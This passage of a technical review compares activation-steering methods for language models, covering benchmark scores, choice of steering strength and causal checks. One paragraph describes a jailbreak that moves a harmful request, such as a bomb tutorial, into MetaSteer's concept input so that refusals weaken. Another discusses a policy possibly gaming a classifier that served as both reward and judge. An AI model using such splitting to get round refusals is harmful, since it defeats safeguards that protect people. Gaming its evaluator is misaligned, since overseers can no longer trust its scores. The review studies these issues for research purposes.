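MetaSteer updates parameters and supplies the concept through the input, so it is not activation editing in the strict sense. It combines fine-tuning and prompting, the two alternatives from which Ostermann and colleagues distinguish steering. Jafari and colleagues accurately describe its effect as a context-dependent shift in activations, but adding a sentence to an ordinary model's prompt also causes such a shift. Jafari and colleagues measure the shift by subtracting the activation without the concept's description from the activation with it, so part of the shift would probably appear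 without any training.

A user can scale or remove HyperSteer's vector, but MetaSteer's weight changes have a fixed size and remain even if the user deletes the description from the prompt. A concept in the prompt may also be easier for users to override, as Wu and colleagues found when they tried to suppress concepts by prompting.

#### Results on unseen concepts

For the Gemma models, the training set had 61,857 answer pairs covering 11,779 concepts. In each pair, the preferred answer shows the concept and the rejected one does not. The table gives AxBench scores on concepts outside the training set, with prompting first and MetaSteer second in each cell.

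| Model | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.74 → 1.42 | 1.77 → 1.47 | 1.06 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.51 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.03 → 1.42 | 1.80 → 1.58 | 1.12 → 1.58 | 1.24 → 1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 → 1.65 | 1.78 → 1.75 | 1.07 → 1.49 | 0.97 → 1.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.22 → 1.68 | 1.80 → 1.82 | 1.10 → 1.27 | 1.32 → 1.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.02 → 1.45 | 1.85 → 1.72 | 1.41 → 1.56 | 1.35 → 1.57 |
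| Qwen3-4B | 1.40 → 1.58 | 1.89 → 1.74 | 1.40 → 1.46 | 1.53 → 1.59 |

MetaSteer's answers expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did on all six models, and they were more fluent. Instruction scores fell on five of the six, most on Gemma-2 2B. The combined gain was smallest on Qwen3-4B, where prompting already worked well. This may be because training mainly teaches a model to follow odd requests in its prompt, which helps most when the model would otherwise ignore them.

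The combined scores from Jafari and colleagues can't be compared with those for HyperSteer or FLAS. Prompting on Gemma-2 2B scores 1.05 in their results but 0.762 in Sun and colleagues' results. Jafari and colleagues' figures match the harmonic mean of the three average scores, whereas AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages those. If one answer scores 2 on all three measures and another scores 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two, AxBench's method gives 1 and the harmonic mean of the averages gives 1.5.

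The prompting baseline also differs from MetaSteer in both its prompt and its weights. Giving the original model MetaSteer's two-part prompt would isolate the effect of the weights. Training the same weights only to imitate the preferred answers would show whether DPO adds anything.

The rejected answers may limit what DPO can teach. The Gemma training set has only 216 of them, one per instruction, and each is reused for every concept. None shows a wrong concept, so the pairs reward showing the requested concept over showing none, but they never directly penalise a model for confusing "legal terminology" with "contract terms".

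MetaSteer transferred to other kinds of requests. On CLaS-Bench, which tests whether a model answers in a requested language, it beat the best earlier method on all six models, scoring 85.8 versus 81.1 on Gemma-2 2B. On PersonalityBench, which tests for requested personality traits, MetaSteer and the best earlier method both scored close to 5 out of 5, and neither had a clear lead.

Because the concept is a separate input, attackers can also move the harmful part of a request into it. Jafari and colleagues split 100 harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a harmful concept. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial became the instruction "tell me something useful", with the bomb recipe as the concept. They found that this could weaken refusals in some cases, so a service that lets users write their own concepts would need to screen them as carefully as the requests.

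## Setting the strength and measuring what the edit costs

Steering with either a trained editor or a single SAE feature requires choosing a strength. The concept doesn't appear if the edit is too weak, and an edit that is too strong makes the answer incoherent and often weakens the model's other abilities.

### Two costs with different baselines

The first side effect to measure is damage to abilities that the edit should leave alone, such as arithmetic. FSRL's collapse on grade-school maths is an example. The baseline is the unedited model, answering the same questions with the same prompt and length limit.

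The second drawback comes from restricting an edit so that people can read it, for example to one layer or one labelled feature. A restricted edit can beat the unedited model and still achieve much less than an unrestricted one, so the right baseline is an unrestricted editor with the same goal and training data. By this measure, Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL) did 38 points worse on HarmBench when it edited one layer instead of several.

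An edit can fail to make the intended change without harming the model's other abilities, or it can make the change and harm them. Suppose the bank from earlier wants its letters to discuss debt. Amplifying a single "debt" feature might change few letters but leave the model's arithmetic intact, while fine-tuning all the weights might change every letter but ruin the arithmetic.

### How AxBench scores an edit

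*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods on open-ended writing. Each method gets a short description of a concept and, if it needs training, 144 examples, half of which contain the concept. The edited model must then follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. The 500 concepts are machine-written labels of SAE features from Gemma Scope.

For each concept, the researchers draw ten instructions and generate answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 strengths. They use five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

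3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any mark is zero, the overall score is zero. A single answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

A made-up sweep of three strengths shows why the harmonic mean is useful. The example applies the formula to the average marks at each strength to keep the arithmetic short.

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
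| Weak | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Strong | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The weak and medium edits have almost the same ordinary average, even though the weak edit's answers barely mention the concept. The harmonic mean separates them clearly, because one low mark pulls the whole score down.

AxBench measures only part of the first cost. Under its prompt, the judge bases the instruction mark on whether the answer is on topic, regardless of how informative it is, so an edited model could get every fact wrong and still earn full marks.

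#### Prompting beats the edits

The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
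| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting ranked first, and even difference-of-means steering outperformed both methods that used an SAE. Increasing the steering strength steadily lowered the instruction score for every activation edit.

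These results also help estimate how much steering suffers when an SAE is limited to the directions in its dictionary. The best-detecting SAE feature and ReFT-r1 each give a single direction and use the same examples, but ReFT-r1 can use any direction. Their scores differ by 0.386. Much of that difference probably comes from the training goal, since ReFT-r1 also learns to produce the concept. The linear probe can use any direction too, but it learns only to detect the concept, and it steers worse than the SAE feature. So the limited dictionary may hurt steering less than the ranking suggests, and less than choosing a direction for how well it detects the concept.

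Low scores can also come from how researchers scale a vector. A vector trained only to make the example answers more likely scored 0.001 at layer 20 of the 2B model. But Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of vector for that layer on new data, and it raised the concept mark by 0.71.

### Choosing features for what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, select features by their effect on the output. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most according to the logit lens. Then they amplify the feature strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and find which of those tokens now ranks highest. The feature's output score is roughly the rise in that token's probability, reduced if the token ranks low. Computing the score requires one pass through the model and no examples of the concept.

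One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary" but has an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no effect at moderate strengths and produced "school school school" at high ones. Amplifying a feature at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 added a mention of hair to a sentence about a girl in a crowd. Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, and few features were good at both detecting and producing a concept.

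On AxBench with Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The layer 31 average is above ReFT-r1's 0.401 but far below prompting's 1.072.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is true only against the SAE scores in the original benchmark, 0.191 and 0.140. Against their own unfiltered scores, the gains are 86% and 21%. They used a different judge and different instructions from the original benchmark. Like Jafari and colleagues, they also averaged each mark before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. Each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so removing a feature apparently removes its concept from the average, while the rival methods were scored on all 500 concepts. The filter helps decide which concepts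 an SAE can steer, but it doesn't supply a better feature for the rest.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steer with large sets of features. SAEs often split one idea into several similar features, and a ranking by activation may include some and miss others. In one test, replacing half of the top 100 features with lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering. Liu and colleagues therefore add features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to less similar features. Success rates rose by 0.02 to 4.5 points in all 24 comparisons on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-2 7B, and fluency hardly changed. With this method, a person reading the log has to interpret a hundred or more features at once.

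The second drawback also depends on the concept. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B toward output formats that the prompt didn't request. A contrastive vector produced valid JSON 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best single SAE feature. For capital letters, the SAE feature succeeded 81.6% of the time and the vector 65.5%. That feature's label mentions rules and conditions in user agreements, so searching the labels for "uppercase" would not have found it.

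### Preference and utility on one scale

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the desired effect and the damage without a judge. For each prompt they prepare two answers that differ in the concept, one with it and one without. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities that the edited model gives to these answers. Then

preference = log(p₊ / p₋)

utility = log((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

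Preference measures which of the two acceptable answers the model favours, and utility measures how much probability remains on either of them rather than on everything else. Both are log-odds, so they share a scale.

Suppose a model can end its letter with "Regards", "Cheers" or many other things, including nonsense.

| Edit toward formality | "Regards" | "Cheers" | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
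| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.41 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Too strong | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.39 | −2.94 |

The moderate edit swaps the two words without losing utility. The strong edit makes the model slightly more formal, but the model writes something different 95% of the time. One weakness of the measure is that it counts an equally good answer in different words as lost utility.

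Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. As strength grew, preference rose nearly linearly and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. LoRA and direct changes to one layer's weights produced curves shaped much like those from steering vectors, so the trade-off between preference and utility is not limited to activation edits.

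#### Leaving the usual region

The explanation that Xu and colleagues propose is that ordinary activations occupy a small region of the space, and that later layers have learned to process only that region. A short step along the concept's direction stays close to it. A long step leaves it, and the later layers then handle the activation badly. They describe the loss with a factor that is 1 inside the region and shrinks outside it:

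D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m is the strength, m₀ is the strength at which the activation lies closest to the region, and L and p control how fast the factor D(m) falls. They model preference as (am + b)D(m) + c and utility as dD(m) + e, where a to e are constants.

With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, D is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. If a = 1, d = 3 and the other constants are zero, preference at those strengths is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, and utility is 2.4, 1.5 and 0.6, so doubling the strength from 2 to 4 lowers both.

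The curves fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, counting separate values for positive and negative strengths, so a close fit is weak evidence for the proposed explanation. A more direct test would measure how far steered activations lie from ordinary ones and check whether utility falls as that distance grows.

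#### Training for both

The remedy that Xu and colleagues test is a training loss called SPLIT. With ℓ₊ = −log p₊ and ℓ₋ = −log p₋, it minimises

λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last term penalizes the model only while its preference is below θ. FSRL's loss has no terms like the first two.

With a steering vector on Gemma-2 9B, SPLIT scored 1.648 on the ten AxBench concepts and RePS scored 1.555. On Qwen2.5-7B, SPLIT led by only 0.009. Across both models and all three kinds of edit, SPLIT had the best overall score in four of six cases, and RePS was slightly ahead in the other two. These tests cover the target concepts and answer quality, but not whether SPLIT protects unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

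### Constant or decaying strength

Most methods apply the same strength at every token. When Xie did this with a reasoning-related feature in Gemma-2 2B at a strength of 600, the model just repeated the word "Since". A strength of 200 kept some accuracy but was still worse than starting strong and fading:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t is the index of the generated token, starting from zero. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3 at the ninth.

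The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| Decaying SAE feature | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| One word added to the prompt ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| Contrastive vector | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 69.6% |

The feature did almost exactly as well as a single added word. An edit that fades this quickly mostly affects how the answer begins, much like the trained vector that promoted "To". Each result comes from a single run. The best decay settings in Xie's ablation have the same scores as the main results, which suggests that Xie chose them partly by their performance on the test problems.

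Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, edit only a short span of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, and rely on attention to carry the edit's influence to later tokens. They prove that, for one attention head with the other activations held fixed, editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The proof needs a mild condition on the head's weights and doesn't extend to a whole model.

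In tests across four models and five tasks, even a one-token edit often kept much of the control and did less damage than editing every token. It also worked for the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that the best rival methods collapsed on MMLU when they edited every token, and produced fragments of web addresses.

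A short or fading edit is a sensible first choice when the opening determines the rest of the answer, as with step-by-step reasoning. A constant strength, which Xie used for the format tests, may still be necessary for a property that has to hold throughout the answer.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

#### Fix a KL budget

A limit on KL divergence rules out strengths that change the model too much. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) adapts a rule from Scalena and colleagues (2024): from a list of candidate strengths, take the largest one that satisfies

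KL(P‖P_α) ≤ ε

where P holds the original probabilities for the next token, P_α holds the edited ones, and ε is the budget. MISVO's Fisher penalty restrains much the same quantity during training.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives a safe steering strength without a search. The KL divergence between the original and steered token distributions is at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. Adding a vector v with strength α just before the LM head W changes the logits by αWv, so any strength up to 2√ε / ‖Wv‖ keeps the divergence within a chosen limit ε. Edits in earlier layers need extra terms to account for the nonlinear effects of the layers the change passes through.

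In the original letter-writing model, with v = (1, 3) and a budget of 0.1, the formula allows a strength of 0.2. The actual divergence at that strength is only 0.017, and a search for the largest strength within the budget would give about 0.475. Most of the difference is because v raises the scores of both words, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the softmax output. If we subtract the shared part from v first, the formula guarantees that a strength of 0.45 stays within the budget.

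The budget ε should serve only as an upper limit on the search, because a successful edit also has to change the probabilities. One way to set ε is to measure how much a plain instruction to show the concept changes those probabilities.

#### Sweep on validation data

Within the budget, the researcher scores several strengths, including zero, and keeps the one with the best harmonic mean. The final score should come from different prompts. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same English prompts they used for scoring, and acknowledge that this may inflate the results. They also include a control, a contrastive vector made from shuffled labels, which shows the effect of an edit that targets no concept.

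The range of strengths tested also matters, because a researcher who stops the sweep too early could wrongly conclude that a feature does nothing. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) extended its sweep to high strengths to catch features that don't respond at lower ones, but 2.7% of the features at layer 20 of a 9B model and 46% at layer 36 still never responded.

#### Test unrelated abilities

Every strength should be tested on the same questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed sample of 2,000 MMLU questions and reports each score as a change from the unedited model. It takes the answer from the model's scores for the option letters, so it doesn't penalise an unusual format. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that on maths questions the edited model often reached the right answer but formatted it in a way the scorer missed. But multiple-choice scores can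 stay steady while the writing collapses, as with FSRL, so the tests should also include some long answers.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adds a conversation test and a direct comparison between edited and unedited answers, in which a win rate below 50% means the edit made the answers worse. With one of its methods, Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept its abilities when steered toward compassion but lost 16 points on MMLU when steered toward honesty. That method edits tokens that fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary, and in this model even neutral text fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary.

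It is hard to guess which abilities to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A broad set of tests is therefore safer than a few that seem related to the concept.

#### Compare with prompting and fine-tuning

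An edit that beats the unedited model may still be a poor choice if a sentence in the prompt has the same effect with less damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks SAE features and their values from a written request. It tested both methods on 14 writing styles while Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions.

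| Model | Method | Style, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

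Auto Steer changed the style more but greatly reduced accuracy. The averages also combine very different results across styles. Steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, while steering it to be "concise" left it at 60.8%. Sprejer and colleagues used the values that the tool chose, so they didn't test whether a weaker edit would better balance style change against accuracy.

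Even when Yang and colleagues varied the strength, no activation edit on Gemma-2 2B or 9B expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. On the 2B model with English prompts, prompting raised the concept mark by 0.96 and lowered the instruction mark by 0.11. LoRA raised the concept mark by 1.08 and lowered the instruction mark by 0.30. The strongest activation edit, A-PSR, which varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept mark by 1.31 and lowered the instruction mark by 0.48. If a prompt can't make the concept strong enough, the larger drop in the instruction mark may be acceptable.

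The overall measure of side effects is the average drop in score across eleven tests, with each drop expressed as a fraction of that test's range. A-PSR's figure on the 9B model is 0.12. An edit that wiped out one ability and spared the other ten would get only 0.09, so the individual tests matter more than the average. Some weak edits improved unrelated scores, and reversing the direction of those edits removed the gains or turned them into losses.

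Comparisons with fine-tuning are rarer. Ostermann and colleagues note that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompting.

### Gains and losses across studies

Scores for the same model often come from tests too different to compare. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the difference-of-means method scores 0.322 in AxBench and 1.055 in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The later study uses ten concepts instead of 500, and the unedited model already scores 0.495 on those ten. On GSM8K, unedited Gemma-2 2B scores 5.8% in Xie's tests and 54.6% in the CRL experiments, because one is the base model and the other is instruction-tuned. MetaSteer and HyperSteer average their AxBench scores differently. Each row below is therefore best read on its own, as a change from the baseline in the last column.

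| Study | Model and edit | Gained | Lost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, SAE feature chosen by label | Readable label | 0.73 on the AxBench score | Prompting |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B layer 20, SAE features filtered by output score | 0.25 on the AxBench score | Concepts without an effective feature | Same features, unfiltered |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and Llama-2 7B, similar features added | 0.02 to 4.5 points of success rate | At most 0.03 of fluency | Same selection without them |
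| Xu and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B, SPLIT vector | 0.09 on the AxBench score | Unrelated abilities not tested | RePS vector |
| Xie | Gemma-2 9B base, decaying SAE feature | 26.8 points on GSM8K | Unrelated abilities not tested | No edit |
| Zhu and Zhu | Four models, edit limited to the first tokens | General abilities better preserved | Often some control | Editing every token |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Auto Steer | 0.36 on style | 19.9 points on MMLU, 2.38 on coherence | Prompting |
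| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B, A-PSR | 1.30 on the concept mark | 0.12 average side effects | No edit |
| Entesari and colleagues | LFM2.5-1.2B, MISVO | 0.59 on the reward | About twice the time per prompt | Best-of-N |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, CRL at one layer | 7.7 points on HarmBench over no edit | 38 points on HarmBench | CRL at several layers |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B, FSRL | SimPO loss down from 6.09 to 2.46 | All 75.7 points on GSM8K | No edit |
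| Jafari and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, MetaSteer | 0.68 on the concept mark | 0.30 on the instruction mark | Prompting |

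## Testing whether the named concept caused the change

An edit can raise a model's score without making the model decide by the named concept. Suppose the bank amplifies a feature labelled "debt", and the model's loan decisions then match an expert panel's more often. The model may already have favoured the right decisions but given them in rambling answers, and the edit may only have made it write a plain "approve" or "refuse". The judge model may give higher marks to any letter that mentions debt. Almost any edit of that size might have helped, for instance by making the model approve fewer people. Or the feature may also track the applicant's age, and age rather than debt may have changed the decisions.

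Six checks help separate these explanations. Doing them in order saves work, since there is little point in asking people to name an effect that a random edit also produces.

| Check | What the researcher compares | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit of equal size | The named edit and many random ones | Any disturbance of that size would have helped |
| Format control | The edited model and an unedited one that can give only valid answers | The edit only fixed the form of the answer |
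| Separate judge | Scores from the training judge and from one that training never used | The gain depends on one judge's errors |
| Removal of the named parts | The full edit and the same edit without the named features | Other parts of the edit did the work |
| Relabelling by people | The label and descriptions by people who see only the outputs | The label describes something else |
| Unrelated task | Effects where the concept matters and where it should not | The edit changes answers of every kind |

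Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask for some of the same evidence in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Under their checklist, a method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, hold up across random seeds, change its target without degrading other abilities, and give explanations that its intended audience finds useful.

### Random edits of equal size

Random edits can have large effects. On HarmBench, amplifying random features gave about half of Control Reinforcement Learning's gain.

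Researchers can match the size of two edits by their length, by the KL divergence they cause, or by how much they distort the activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* takes the last approach with Qwen3-1.7B, comparing the suppression of three features at once with edits along 50 random directions. Both kinds of edit made the activation about 1.5 times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees. Suppressing the features left placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, while the random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size.

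The random directions did a different kind of damage, cutting the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Common checks for looping or for answers that are too long or too short can miss this. Some settings passed those checks even though variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

Comparing a trained edit with a random direction is too easy a test, because training has already discarded thousands of worse edits. A fairer control is an edit trained the same way at a randomly chosen location in the model. Wang and Veitch's experiment, described later in this section, shows how much difference this can make.

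### How much of CRL's MMLU gain is format

CRL raised the MMLU score by an average of 3.31 points over three seeds. The unedited Gemma-2 2B often answers with an asterisk or a blank space instead of A, B, C or D. The scorer marks these answers wrong, even when the model gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

Constrained decoding removes this problem by letting the model choose only among the four letters. Cho and colleagues ran the comparison with one seed.

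| Version | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| No edit, any answer allowed | 51.5% |
| No edit, four letters only | 55.19% |
| CRL | 55.55% |

The format control, which restricts the model to valid answers, adds 3.69 points without changing any activations. That is 91% of CRL's 4.05-point gain in this run, leaving a difference of 0.36 points. If the restricted model correctly answers about 55% of the questions it first answered invalidly, roughly 6.7% of its original answers were invalid.

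Cho and colleagues credit the remaining 0.36 points to the learned features. That is about 50 questions if the run used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, and with only one seed, we can't tell whether the difference would recur. CRL added a similar amount in another of their comparisons, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55.2% to 55.7% and adding CRL raised it to 56.1%. Judging by the starting score, these runs probably also restricted the answers.

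A better test would restrict both models to the four answer letters and run several seeds, with random features as a further control. Until then, the features in CRL's MMLU log are not good evidence of the model's reasons for choosing an answer, because most of the measured benefit can come from getting the model to print a letter at all.

### One classifier as reward and judge

On HarmBench, the same small RoBERTa-based classifier supplied CRL's reward and scored the test. A policy could therefore score well by exploiting the classifier's errors, and new test prompts wouldn't reveal this because the classifier makes the same kinds of error on them. The answers were also only 32 tokens long, so a policy could learn to produce openings that the classifier counts as refusals, even if the model would go on to comply.

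Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the gain partly reflects optimisation against the classifier. They cite the random features as partial evidence that something else is involved, because these gave about half the gain without any training on the classifier's decisions. But the trained policy added the other half, which could have been inflated by using the same classifier for training and evaluation.

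The rule of always amplifying the most active feature provides better evidence against inflation, because it also involves no training and did almost as well as CRL. Cho and colleagues call for a separate evaluator and a standard set of attacks. Longer answers would also help.

A separate judge is useful only if it agrees with people. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers from Gemma-2 9B. Yang and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the people. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one more person, but these people didn't agree very closely with each other.

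Agreement between human raters and the judge can also vary with the concept. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers Qwen 3.5 9B when it plays the part of a user making requests. Thirty people rated 200 requests for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. As the steering strength rose from zero to its highest setting, the average human rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The overall correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.80, but for informality it was only 0.44, so a good overall correlation is weak support for a claim about one named trait. People also agreed least with one another about informality, so the low correlation may be partly due to the concept itself.

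### Removing and renaming the parts

If edits to the named features produce a gain, removing those edits and keeping the rest should eliminate the gain. Ferrao and colleagues ran this test by setting FSRL's style edits to zero. The bank could do the same with the edits to its "debt" features, then compare the result with removing edits to an equal number of randomly chosen features.

Removing one feature at a time can miss the effect of features that substitute for one another. The three features in the Qwen3-1.7B experiment had labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left soup recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suppressed all three at the same strength setting, the recipes and instructions stayed grammatical but lost their content. The joint edit has almost twice the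 norm of a single one, so the comparison with matched random directions matters here.

The same result fails the check on unrelated tasks, because a label about philosophy or wonder gives no reason to expect a change in a soup recipe. CRL's MMLU policy also fails, since it lowered accuracy on grade-school maths. Researchers should write down beforehand which tasks an edit should not affect, because it is easy to invent a link between two tasks after seeing the scores.

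Even when a feature does control the behaviour, its label may describe only part of what it does. One Qwen feature is labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active on such disclaimers. With no edit, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity included a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model dropped the disclaimer and answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Testing only one strength would have missed one of these effects. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2 2B made the model speak as a collective "we", with no loss of coherence.

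CRL's maths logs raise similar doubts. A feature for the word "vice" appeared in 11 answers that steering corrected and 4 that it made wrong. A feature labelled as mathematical notation and geometry appeared in 7 that it corrected and 16 that it made wrong. Chance may again explain some of the imbalance, but Cho and colleagues also conclude that the labels are of limited use for predicting the effects of steering.

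To test a label properly, a researcher can show people unedited answers and answers edited at several strengths, without the label, and ask them to describe the difference. Other people then try to match each description to the right label among several wrong ones. Language models can help read the outputs. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge model's decisions about which outputs showed an effect matched a person's on 92% of 191 outputs. This check covers only whether the judge reads the outputs correctly, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the effect is specific to the feature.

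Automatic scores for features are a poor substitute. Most measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its written label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that this mixes the feature's quality with the label's, and proposes tests that need no label. Features that are easier to interpret also may not steer much better. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compares 90 SAEs trained on Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 3B, and finds only a weak positive association between interpretability and steering success on AxBench.

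### A signal that is easy to detect and hard to control

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of hallucination in three medical models and one general model. They tested each model on medical questions from four datasets, giving 16 model-dataset pairs. Just before each answer, they used a linear probe on the activations of neurons in one layer to predict whether the answer would be wrong.

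The table gives detection scores on the same scale as AxBench's, where guessing scores 0.5. The fourth column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the score a rule would get by ranking questions only by the hallucination rate of the dataset they came from.

| Model | Probe, all datasets | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone | Probe, MedMCQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 | 0.722 |
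| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 | 0.612 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 | 0.859 |

Random sets of 500 neurons did almost as well as the best probe, and choosing neurons carefully helped only with sets smaller than about 50. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons that carry overlapping information.

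The calculated column suggests that the probes for two of the models may have been recognising the dataset. PMC-LLaMA was wrong on 75% of the questions in one dataset and 7% in another, so a probe that only recognised the dataset would score 0.76, nearly the same as the real probe. Within MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA were only modestly better than guessing, while the probe for Llama-3.1 still worked well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also reports large differences between datasets, with detection scores from 0.61 to 0.97 for probes of two to nine neurons on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B.

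Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to reduce hallucination on held-out questions. They edited the neurons that contributed most, the main direction of variation, or the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. Their controls included random neurons and unrelated directions. Editing the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger edits did not make correct answers more likely. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 pairs.

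Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect. Llama-3.1 hallucinated on only 89 questions in one dataset, so the fifth of the data held back for testing contains about 18 hallucinations. The most convincing case is the same model on the two exam datasets, where detection scores were 0.86 and 0.79 and the held-back questions include roughly 220 and 600 hallucinations.

All the edits had small effects, so the study mainly shows that these edits at one layer did not work. Vankadaru and colleagues do not rule out that edits across several layers would work. AxBench's linear probe also detected concepts well but steered poorly. LLM-CAS, however, chose its neurons by their effect on a reward instead of by detection, and it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy.

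### Whether a successful edit shows where a concept is

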